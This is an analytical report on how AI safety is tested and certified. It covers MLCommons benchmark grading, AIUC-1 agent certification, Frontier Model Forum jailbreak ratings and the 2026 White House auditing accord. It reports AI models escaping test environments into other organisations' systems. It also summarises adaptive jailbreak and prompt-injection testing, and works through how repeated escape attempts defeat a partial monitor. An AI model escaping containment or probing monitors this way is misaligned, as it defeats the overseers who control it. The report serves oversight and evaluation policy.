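| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference using models that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. It takes the two that score best and uses the worse of their scores as the reference, so at least two such models are certain to get a Good or better.

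Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 228 of 12,000 replies, a score of 1.9%. The table shows its grade in four different markets. (All the scores are invented.)

| Scores of the two best small open models | Reference score | Chatbot's ratio | Chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% and 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.48 | Very Good |
| 1.2% and 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.95 | Good |
| 0.6% and 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.58 | Fair |
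| 0.5% and 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.17 | Poor |

The chatbot gives the same 228 bad replies in every row. Between the second and third rows, somebody released one small model with a score of 0.6%. If MLCommons updated the reference, that release alone would lower the chatbot's grade from Good to Fair.

Ghosh and colleagues intend the grades to be relative because they think the reference will improve and expectations will rise with it, whereas a fixed pass mark might soon be too easy. Relative grades also suit a buyer who has already decided to get a chatbot and is choosing between several. But they also say the single grade should help people decide whether to release or buy a system at all. For that, people need to know how often the system fails, and in a weak market a "Good" chatbot could fail often. If the reference's failure rate were 4%, a chatbot could give 700 bad replies in 12,000 and still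 be graded Good.

The grader's mistakes also affect the ratio. MLCommons tuned the panel to miss as few bad replies as possible, so it flags many acceptable ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this does limited damage to the grades because the reference system is subject to the same false alarms, but the arithmetic only partly supports their argument.

Suppose the panel catches every bad reply but also flags 1% of the acceptable ones. If the reference's true failure rate is 1.5%, its measured rate will be about 2.5%. A safer chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% should get a ratio of 0.33 and a Very Good, but its measured rate is about 1.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.60 and a Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 4.5% should get a Poor, but its measured rate is about 5.5%, which gives a ratio of 2.2 and a Fair. Shared false alarms pull every ratio towards 1, so bad systems look better than they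 are and good ones look worse. A perfect chatbot would have a measured rate of 1%, ten times the limit for Excellent.

These error rates are invented, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error around a score can span more than one grade. Chance also affects grades, especially for single hazards. With 1,000 prompts, a chatbot can give one bad reply and still be rated Excellent in that category. A chatbot with a true failure rate of three in 1,000 would give at most one bad reply about 20% of the time, even with a flawless grader.

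### Sponsors among the graded

MLCommons is a non-profit whose board balances academia, small companies and large ones. Anyone could join the group that wrote the benchmark, and its members decided by consensus on questions such as which hazards to include. The paper's many contributors include staff of NVIDIA, Meta, Google, Intel and Qualcomm, along with people from Stanford, Oxford and the European Commission. Its three chairs came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. There was no public comment period, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation.

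MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first results because the public was most interested in them. It also included Mistral and, as a control, an older model from a non-profit. Companies that sponsored the work could choose whether to be included, so a sponsor that expected a grade of Poor could stay out. The published grades may therefore be somewhat better than those the market as a whole would receive.

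MLCommons set the standard for Excellent so high that no system it tested met it, including its participants' own. It probably would not have done so if it only wanted to flatter them. It also published grades for named systems. But the grades carry no penalty, so a developer whose system gets a Fair risks only lost business.

### Attackers who adapt

The prompts imitate users who ask outright for something harmful and users who know a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither kind of user is an expert, and each test consists of one prompt and one reply. Ghosh and colleagues say that a skilled attacker who adapted to a particular model would do much better.

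Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that fixed test sets overstate how well a system resists people who can change their approach. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval let a program revise its prompts after each attempt, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one system often failed on another, and a single list of prompts for all systems cannot reflect that difference. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) likewise lists AILuminate among the benchmarks that understate the risk from repeated attempts. Both companies have a commercial interest in more elaborate tests, but MLCommons concedes the same point.

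MLCommons has since built a second benchmark, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduced version 0.5. It uses the same hazards and grading rules as the first benchmark, and measures how far a system's safety falls when jailbreaks are applied to the prompts. Some tests add an image to the text.

In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which gives the results for text, no system earned an Excellent and three earned a Very Good. MLCommons withheld every system's name, including those of the top scorers, whereas NSS Labs stopped naming only the vendors with low scores in 2019. MLCommons also had a better reason. It warned that the grader's error rates were "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions", so a marking error could have harmed a named company. The tests were also in English only, covered few models and still allowed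 just one prompt and one reply.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* encourages companies to use the results to set targets, fix problems and test again. That is reasonable for internal work, where a grading error wastes an engineer's afternoon. It would be less reasonable if a customer wrote the same target into a contract.

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5 as a draft. By then the original safety benchmark had public results for French as well as English, with Chinese and Hindi in development. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, another group is working on a standard for agent reliability.

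### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC already sells a certificate for AI agents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors who included Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders. Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) reports that it has since raised $40 million. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and the auditing firms describe how a company gets certified.

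1. *Scope.* The company chooses which of its agents to certify. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company also decides what counts as one, and which tools and data the audit will cover. Schellman, the first approved audit firm, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
2. *Audit.* The company hires an audit firm that AIUC has approved. Sensiba, which has provisional approval, says the auditor must review the agent's code, settings and logs.
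3. *Attack.* AIUC tests the agent itself. Sensiba puts the number of hostile prompts in the thousands.
4. *Certificate.* The auditor writes the report and AIUC issues the certificate. A company that already manages its AI risks well may need only five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.
5. *Retests.* AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit takes place once a year.

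The third step is the main advance over a privacy seal or a security questionnaire because it involves attacking the product. CFO Dive reported that more than 900 technical tests of an agent platform belonging to the accounting firm KPMG found no critical or major vulnerability. The tests covered prompt injection, made-up answers and unsafe content, among other things.

A clean run of 900 tests is still weak evidence against rare faults. An agent that fails badly on one test in 1,000 would have about a 41% chance (0.999^900) of completing 900 independent tests without a bad failure, and it may handle thousands of requests a day in use.

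Quarterly retests are more frequent than the card industry's yearly penetration tests, but a maker may still change its agent many times between retests. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results as well.

Buyers may not think to ask, because certified companies can also display a badge. Since June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that keeps a public registry of providers' security assessments, has let certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, says the mark signals independent validation through quarterly red teaming. TRUSTe's seal also implied regular reviews, but visitors to websites that displayed it could not see which reviews TRUSTe had skipped.

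### Who picks the auditor

The company under audit picks its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial there, and now has more auditors to choose from. BSI, a large British certifier, now offers these audits too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, which could affect how closely they read a client's documents.

But the company cannot shop around for the attack tests, as merchants could for card-security scans, because AIUC runs them all, and a lenient auditor could not make an agent resist prompt injection. Auditor shopping under AIUC-1 therefore matters most for requirements that a company can meet through documentation.

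Some of these requirements concern the worst harms. CompliancePoint's summary of the society heading says that companies should "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the safety and society headings because documents alone can satisfy some of their requirements. A certificate may therefore rest on thousands of test attacks for leaks of customer records but only on a written policy for catastrophic risks.

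Avani Desai's opinion article about a White House AI agreement, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), has the summary line "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells such audits, as the article discloses. For AIUC-1, AIUC approves the auditors. It also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. By contrast, outside bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI.

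AIUC gets outside advice from a consortium that, according to KPMG, has grown to more than 250 security leaders at large companies. Many presumably buy agents, which gives them good reason to want a strict standard. But KPMG announced that it was joining the consortium, which helps shape standards for agents, when it announced its own certificate. If many certified companies join, the group will look more like the vendor-heavy committees that write other standards.

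### Does an insurer have better incentives?

Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were too high. AIUC's founders reply that a rating agency lost nothing directly when a bond failed, whereas AIUC would lose money if a certified agent did damage. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describe this as the tester having "skin in the game".

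This is a better answer than TRUSTe had, since TRUSTe had no insurance claims to pay when a certified website misused people's data. Its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. According to the podcast notes, the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors take on risks, so those investors may pay many of the claims.

Suppose AIUC earns $40,000 from certifying a weak agent, and the yearly premium to insure it is $20,000. The agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim, so the expected loss is $100,000. (The figures are invented.)

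- If AIUC takes the whole premium and pays the whole claim, it expects to lose $40,000 on this customer. It should refuse the certificate, demand repairs or charge more.
- If AIUC takes a tenth of the premium and pays a tenth of the claim, it earns $42,000 and expects to pay $10,000. It comes out $32,000 ahead by certifying the agent.

In the second case, AIUC still has some reason to be careful, because investors who kept losing money on certified agents would eventually raise their prices or leave. But that could take years, and a start-up with $40 million to spend on growth may have other priorities in the meantime.

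The first case also has a problem, because an insurer can raise the premium on a risky agent and insure it anyway. Neely argues that pricing disciplines companies faster than any framework document, and a high premium would give an agent's maker a reason to fix it. But a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how high the premium is. Buyers would learn more from a published premium for a standard amount of cover than from the certificate.

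Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to care about harm that the policy does not cover. Neely repeats the example of a $20 coding agent that causes $200 million of damage, and tells executives to ask what the insurer excluded. If a policy pays at most $5 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $5 million or $200 million. People who never learn that an agent harmed them will not file a claim. The incentive should therefore work best for frequent, traceable losses, such as a wrongly issued refund, and worst for catastrophic misuse, where AIUC-1 can also accept documents instead of tests.

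An insurer can learn from claims which agents went wrong, an advantage the card industry's council lacked. If AIUC insures only agents it has certified, it will have no uncertified group for comparison. But it could still check whether agents that did better in its tests led to fewer claims, and drop the tests that don't predict claims. Publishing the results would give outsiders the first direct evidence of the certificate's assurance quality.

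### The accountants' certificate

In October 2026 AIUC gained an established partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They are offering a certificate that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy reported that the certificate was still being piloted, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

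The AICPA already governs SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a company, such as a cloud provider, protects its customers' data. Many corporate buyers ask for it, so a certificate with the AICPA's name could spread much faster than one from a start-up.

SOC 2 also shows how a respected report can lose value. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, from April 2026, says that technology vendors have brought some efficiencies, but that their promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about credibility. Here too, the company being examined chooses and pays the accountant. If customers ask only whether a report exists, the company has good reason to pick the quickest accountant.

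Accountants check one another's work through peer review, and the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help reviewers find weaknesses in SOC 2 work. AIUC-1 could use a similar system, since AIUC currently approves its own auditors. But peer reviewers mostly read files to check whether an accountant followed the procedure and kept the evidence. They would need quite different skills to judge whether an attack on an agent was any good. A second team could check this by attacking a random sample of certified agents, much as engineering colleges remeasured factory smoke in Gujarat.

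### CREST and the testers themselves

CREST accredits security testing firms and sets exams for their staff, though it does not certify AI systems. Its income comes largely from the firms it accredits, but their customers can insist on the accreditation, which gives CREST a reason to protect its reputation.

The Bank of England has run CBEST since 2014, a scheme in which testers attack a bank's live systems using the methods of real criminals or hostile states. The bank being tested hires and pays the testers, but it must choose an accredited firm. Regulators follow the exercise, see the findings and expect the bank to fix what went wrong. A bank that hired a weak team would therefore have to explain the result to an official who has seen many other tests, which few merchants with a card-security certificate have to do.

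Accreditation is reliable only if the exams behind it are. In August 2020, notes on CREST's exams from the training files of NCC Group, a large British testing firm, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, and CREST opened an inquiry. AILuminate's secret prompts have the same weakness, because the organisations with most to gain from a good result see them every time they take the test. MLCommons can swap in fresh prompts from its reserve, but CREST's practical exam in breaking into computers takes far longer to rebuild.

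CREST's AI charter, from July 2026, deals with the responsible use of AI in security work. Rules for using AI in testing might cover whether a person must confirm a flaw that a model reports, or whether a tester may paste a client's code into an outside chatbot. Rules for testing AI systems would cover other matters, such as how many times to repeat an attack that works only occasionally, or how to plant an instruction in a document that an agent will read. A firm that uses AI to scan ordinary websites could follow all the rules for using AI without ever having attacked a chatbot. A company that wants its agent tested should therefore ask the firm for examples of agents it has broken into, whether or not the firm has signed the charter.

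## The frontier developers' own standards bodies

Frontier developers rely on outside bodies such as MLCommons and CREST, but since 2023 several have also paid for their own, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes definitions and methods for testing. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another such body, which might also certify their auditors. At the end of that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House and promised to hire outside auditors, but it does not define what makes an auditor independent.

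### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its first aims included promoting safety standards and independent evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum is a non-profit with the US tax status meant for trade associations. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole.

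Members are supposed to develop and deploy frontier models. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by common benchmarks or by tests of dangerous capabilities. This lets in companies up to about a year behind the leader, but the threshold rises with every release. The membership requirement leaves out the companies that buy AI models and the laboratories that test them. AMTSO's vendors outnumbered its testers three to one, whereas everyone on the Forum's board represents a developer.

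The Frontier Model Forum's mandates are to identify good practice, advance the science and help people share information. It has no mandate to inspect or punish members. The Forum says it does not lobby, though it lists testimony to a House subcommittee on AI security in June 2026. US law doesn't generally treat such testimony as lobbying, but the testimony still presents the members' methods to legislators.

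In October 2023 the Forum defined red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems and products to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The definition is broad in some useful ways. "Systems and products" includes the filters and tools around a model, and under "capabilities" a tester can report that a model could help with something dangerous even if no user has asked it to.

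The definition leaves almost everything else to the developer, including which harms to look for, who looks for them, for how long, and what to do about the results. A developer would meet the definition by having its own staff spend an afternoon on a written list of attacks, or by giving outside chemists two months with an unreleased model. That breadth is acceptable in a definition, but a developer that reports red-teaming its model in this sense has told readers very little about how well it did so.

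The Forum's later papers dealt more with evaluations in general. In 2024 it published early best practices for safety evaluations and a preliminary classification of pre-release tests. In April 2025 it began a series of technical reports on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer names the capabilities it would consider dangerous, sets its own thresholds for them, and describes the safeguards it would add if they were reached.

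The Forum now deals mainly with severe risks to public safety, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, which is a narrower focus than its 2023 definition. A developer's staff may well know more about these risks than most outsiders, and mistakes could be catastrophic. But the narrower focus means less attention to bias, defamation and privacy, which the phrase "harmful outputs" could cover.

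### Rating jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum came closer to a standard for measurement with a framework for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak in four categories and combine the scores into a tier.

1. *Capability gain* concerns how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do.
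2. *Capability scope* concerns how wide a range of abilities it unlocks.
3. *Ease of deployment* concerns how readily an attacker can use it.
4. *Ease of discovery* concerns how readily an attacker could find it.

(The Forum's announcement names the categories without defining them, so these glosses are only the natural reading.)

The framework is needed because an attack success rate counts every successful jailbreak equally, even though one that gets a model to break into a hospital network matters much more than one that gets it to explain a well-known attack. A shared scale would help developers fix the worst jailbreaks first and let outside researchers argue for a higher rating in terms the developer has already accepted.

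However, a rating only applies to a jailbreak that somebody has found. A developer with no top-rated jailbreaks may have a safe model or may hardly have looked, and the ratings don't show which. The framework provides a way to sort the results of red teaming, but no standard for how much red teaming is enough.

The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give similar ratings, and whether the ratings correspond to real differences in risk. A raw agreement rate could be misleading, because assessors can often agree by chance. Suppose two assessors each put 70% of jailbreaks in the lowest of three tiers, 20% in the middle and 10% in the highest. Even if both assigned tiers at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 54% of jailbreaks (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), so an agreement rate of 60% would be only slightly better than chance.

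If all the assessors worked for members, close agreement among them would still not show that their ratings were right. Developers have a reason to prefer low ratings, because a high rating brings pressure to fix the problem quickly. In the scanner study, an approved vendor reported a card shop's open database as a minor problem and certified the shop. The Forum could test for similar leniency by giving the same jailbreaks to members' staff and to outside security researchers, then comparing their ratings.

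People outside the Forum can comment by email until 21 December 2026. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and use the relevant ones, but did not promise to publish them when it announced the process. In 2017 the OWASP Top 10's new leaders asked critics to file corrections publicly, which made it hard to ignore a good objection. Some secrecy makes more sense here because a comment might include a working jailbreak, but the Forum could remove such details and publish the rest.

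### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The article gave the body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

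The Authority would write standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Its working group had considered several well-known people as chief executive. No launch appears to have been announced by early December, and the companies had not said what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules.

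The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of its rules and can review its penalties.

| | FINRA | The Standards Authority, on the September reports |
|---|---|---|
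| Who must join | Most US brokerage firms that deal with the public, by law | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | No government body |
| Who sits on the board | More people from outside the industry than from inside it | Unknown |
| What follows a failure | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Unknown |
| Who approves the auditors | A separate board under the SEC | Possibly the Authority itself |

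A brokerage firm can't leave FINRA to escape its rules without giving up most of its business. An AI developer that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could resign and go on selling its models, unless customers or insurers insisted on membership. The chemical industry's trade association had the same problem with Responsible Care and never expelled a member in the code's early years.

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, according to Stan, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The lack of oversight is poor evidence that they were trying to avoid it, though they chose to continue without it.

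The power to certify auditors could matter more than any testing rule. FINRA doesn't certify brokers' auditors. They must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and answers to the SEC. If the Standards Authority certified auditors, the companies under audit would jointly decide who was fit to audit them.

Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from each of three developers. If it writes a harsh report on one of them, the chance that this client renews falls from 95% to 80%, which costs the firm an expected $750,000 next year. Suppose the report also creates a 10% risk that the Authority withdraws the firm's certificate, which would lose it all three clients. That risk adds as much as $1.5 million to the expected loss. (All the figures are invented.) Even if the Authority hardly ever used this power, auditors could fear it more than losing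 the client.

A careful certifier could also use this power to turn away firms that sell quick, favourable reports, which would protect strict auditors from being undercut. The effect would depend on who made the decisions and whether a rejected auditor could appeal to anyone outside the industry.

### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Several AI executives then called for the industry to slow down.

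On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a two-page accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for NVIDIA, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, are not among the signatories. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump told federal agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence".)

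Each company made four commitments, which the accord calls layers of "controls and audits".

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do, and how well they follow its intentions, during training and use. It covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. *An internal team.* Staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
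3. *An outside assessor.* An independent auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the teams and from the internal and outside auditors, and see that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. For now the accord is voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

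### The December and January deadlines

The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
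| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The hiring deadline also falls a month before the company must have its own minimum standards. An auditor that helps write those standards will be auditing its own work, while one that doesn't may have agreed to a price and scope without knowing what it has to check.

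### "Operating as intended"

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak control can pass if it works as designed.

In a hypothetical example, a developer builds a monitor to catch 60% of an agent's attempts to leave its test environment. An auditor stages 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches 612, and the auditor truthfully reports that the monitor works as intended. Yet an agent that makes five independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one past the monitor (1 − 0.6^5). Responsible Care's certifiers similarly confirmed that a plant had the plans and targets the code required, regardless of what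 it emitted.

An auditor could do much better than this if the developer's standards set a demanding level for each control and a second group of experts judged whether that level was high enough. The accord allows this but doesn't require it.

The accord also lets a company choose between an "auditor", who usually examines records and procedures, and an "evaluator", who may attack the model. The accord never mentions red teaming, so a company could apparently keep its commitment without letting any outsider try to break its safeguards.

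Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, points out other gaps. The accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, explain their methods and submit to outside quality review.

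The reported text also doesn't specify what happens if the company and its auditor disagree. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board, and the public has no right to see it. A director who reads a bad report can demand repairs, but customers and regulators may never learn about the report.

### Speed, expertise and access

Supporters of self-regulation say it is quicker than legislation, and the deadlines lend this some support. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law, and one, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. Most of its main measures would take 18 months to start.

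The Forum's record is less impressive. It had existed for about three years when it published its jailbreak ratings. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said at the time that there had previously been no agreed way to assess how serious a jailbreak was. Developers seem to move fastest under pressure from an incident or a government.

Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex, and he praised the companies' self-policing. This argument from expertise helps to justify his opposition to federal AI legislation. Huang said at the same event that there was no conflict between innovation and safety. NVIDIA sells chips to other developers, so rules that slowed those developers down would probably reduce its sales.

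Outsiders can acquire the expertise, however. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models for three years. In its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. It may be tactful partly because it depends largely on developers' cooperation for access to their models. Still, its work shows that a body with no product to sell can test frontier models competently.

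Access is the strongest of the three arguments. The summer's incidents happened during testing, and the institute likewise says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. An inspector who saw only the finished product would have missed the incidents. This is a reason for rules that give outsiders access during development, but it doesn't show that developers should write those rules by themselves.

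Some commentators favour private standards but do not fully endorse the present arrangements. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left questions unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued before the accord that AI companies needed independent standard-setting and auditing, but that a regulator under White House control was the wrong way to provide them. On that view, a standards body run by the developers would not be independent, even if it kept politicians out.

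### Auditors, small firms and secrecy

Professional auditors have been among the most specific critics. Besides Desai, an auditor of technology companies called for rules for the profession in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both critics would profit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. But the Gujarat trial supports their main worry, since auditors there reported far more violations once factories could no longer choose and pay them.

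The market for auditing frontier developers is also much smaller than the market for auditing factories in Gujarat. A strict auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others. There are only six signatories, so an auditor who lost one could lose a sixth of the possible customers for this kind of work, and the other five might hear why.

Desai also warns that an expensive process would shut out small developers and leave gaps in the market. To use invented figures, a $2 million audit would take 0.004% of the yearly revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $10 million. If customers came to expect the audit, the large companies would have written a rule that hurt their smaller competitors far more than themselves, whether or not they meant to. Desai proposes matching the requirements to the risk, so a small firm with a modest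 product would face a lighter assessment. Desai's own firm would gain customers if small developers could afford audits.

Secrecy is a problem because the people best placed to notice a danger work for the company. According to Duball, The New York Times, which had seen company emails, reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them. The kind of internal team the accord requires might have given those employees a better route to the board, but it would not have told anyone outside the company. A rule requiring the company to publish serious warnings once it had dealt with the immediate danger would do more for customers.

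Other critics doubt self-regulation itself. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it. Both have ties to companies with a stake in the outcome, though neither was obviously speaking for them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection would apply even to a well-run standards body, because a developer that feared falling behind would still have a reason to cut its testing short.

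### The antitrust suit

A group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of Grok, on 18 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

The companies had taken different positions on whether safety work needed legal protection. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could talk about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

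The suit is about the pace of development, not testing standards, and the difference matters legally. An agreement to slow down resembles an agreement to limit output, which courts often treat as harshly as price-fixing. A shared method for rating jailbreaks is much closer to ordinary standards work. The subscribers, like NSS Labs, will also have to show that the companies agreed with one another.

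The White House accord may make the line harder to draw. It commits six companies, some of them direct competitors, to regular meetings on safety standards, and a standard that no model could meet for six months would in effect delay everyone's next release. The president's signature doesn't protect them from antitrust liability. In 1940, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity for propping up petrol prices.

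Federal oversight might have helped protect the Standards Authority from antitrust claims. Courts have shielded some rules of the securities industry's self-regulators from such claims because the SEC supervises those rules. Without a similar supervisor, the Authority would have to rely on the ordinary protections for standards bodies, which require a balance of interests. AMTSO never had to prove it met that requirement, and a body founded by three developers would have trouble meeting it unless it gave real power to people who don't build AI models. An audit firm that the Authority refused to certify could then claim, much as NSS Labs did, that the companies it was supposed to test had combined to shut it out.

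## Proposals to change who hires and pays the evaluator

Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord will choose and pay its own auditor. Some proposals would give that choice to a neutral body or to the government. Others would leave it with the companies but try to make evaluators more competent. Still others would protect researchers who evaluate systems without being hired to do so.

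| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Where the money comes from | Who sets the method | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation clearinghouse | A federal clearinghouse | Fees from developers that opt in | Accredited auditors, within minimum standards | The clearinghouse |
| FINRA-style regulator, on conditions | A group of public-interest institutions | Developers pay for shared tools, but not for writing standards | A body that takes no industry money | Still open |
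| UK roadmap | The company under assessment | That company | Technical standards, many of them unfinished | Perhaps a future professional body |
| Evaluators' own standards | Usually the developer | Developers and donors | Evaluators | No outside body so far |
| Government evaluators or licences | The government | Public money, unless Congress adds fees | A new federal regulator | Congress and the courts |
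| Protection for outside researchers | Nobody, since they choose themselves | Grants, employers or their own savings | Each researcher | Anyone who can repeat the attack |

### A clearinghouse for audits

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes the most direct change. Developers who opted in would pay a fee to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit audit firms against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Developers would therefore fund the work without choosing who did it. The fees would also help new audit firms get started.

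The closest test of this idea is the Gujarat trial, which made factory auditors far more truthful. But the trial also relied on surprise repeat measurements, which are not among the plan's four main recommendations.

The plan's main weakness is that developers can opt out. A company that expects a bad report has the least reason to join, so buyers or governments would have to require a clearinghouse audit.

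Expertise is also scarce. Suppose five firms can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but two have recently worked for the developer and a third has no staff free. The clearinghouse is left with two candidates, and the developer can probably guess which one it will get.

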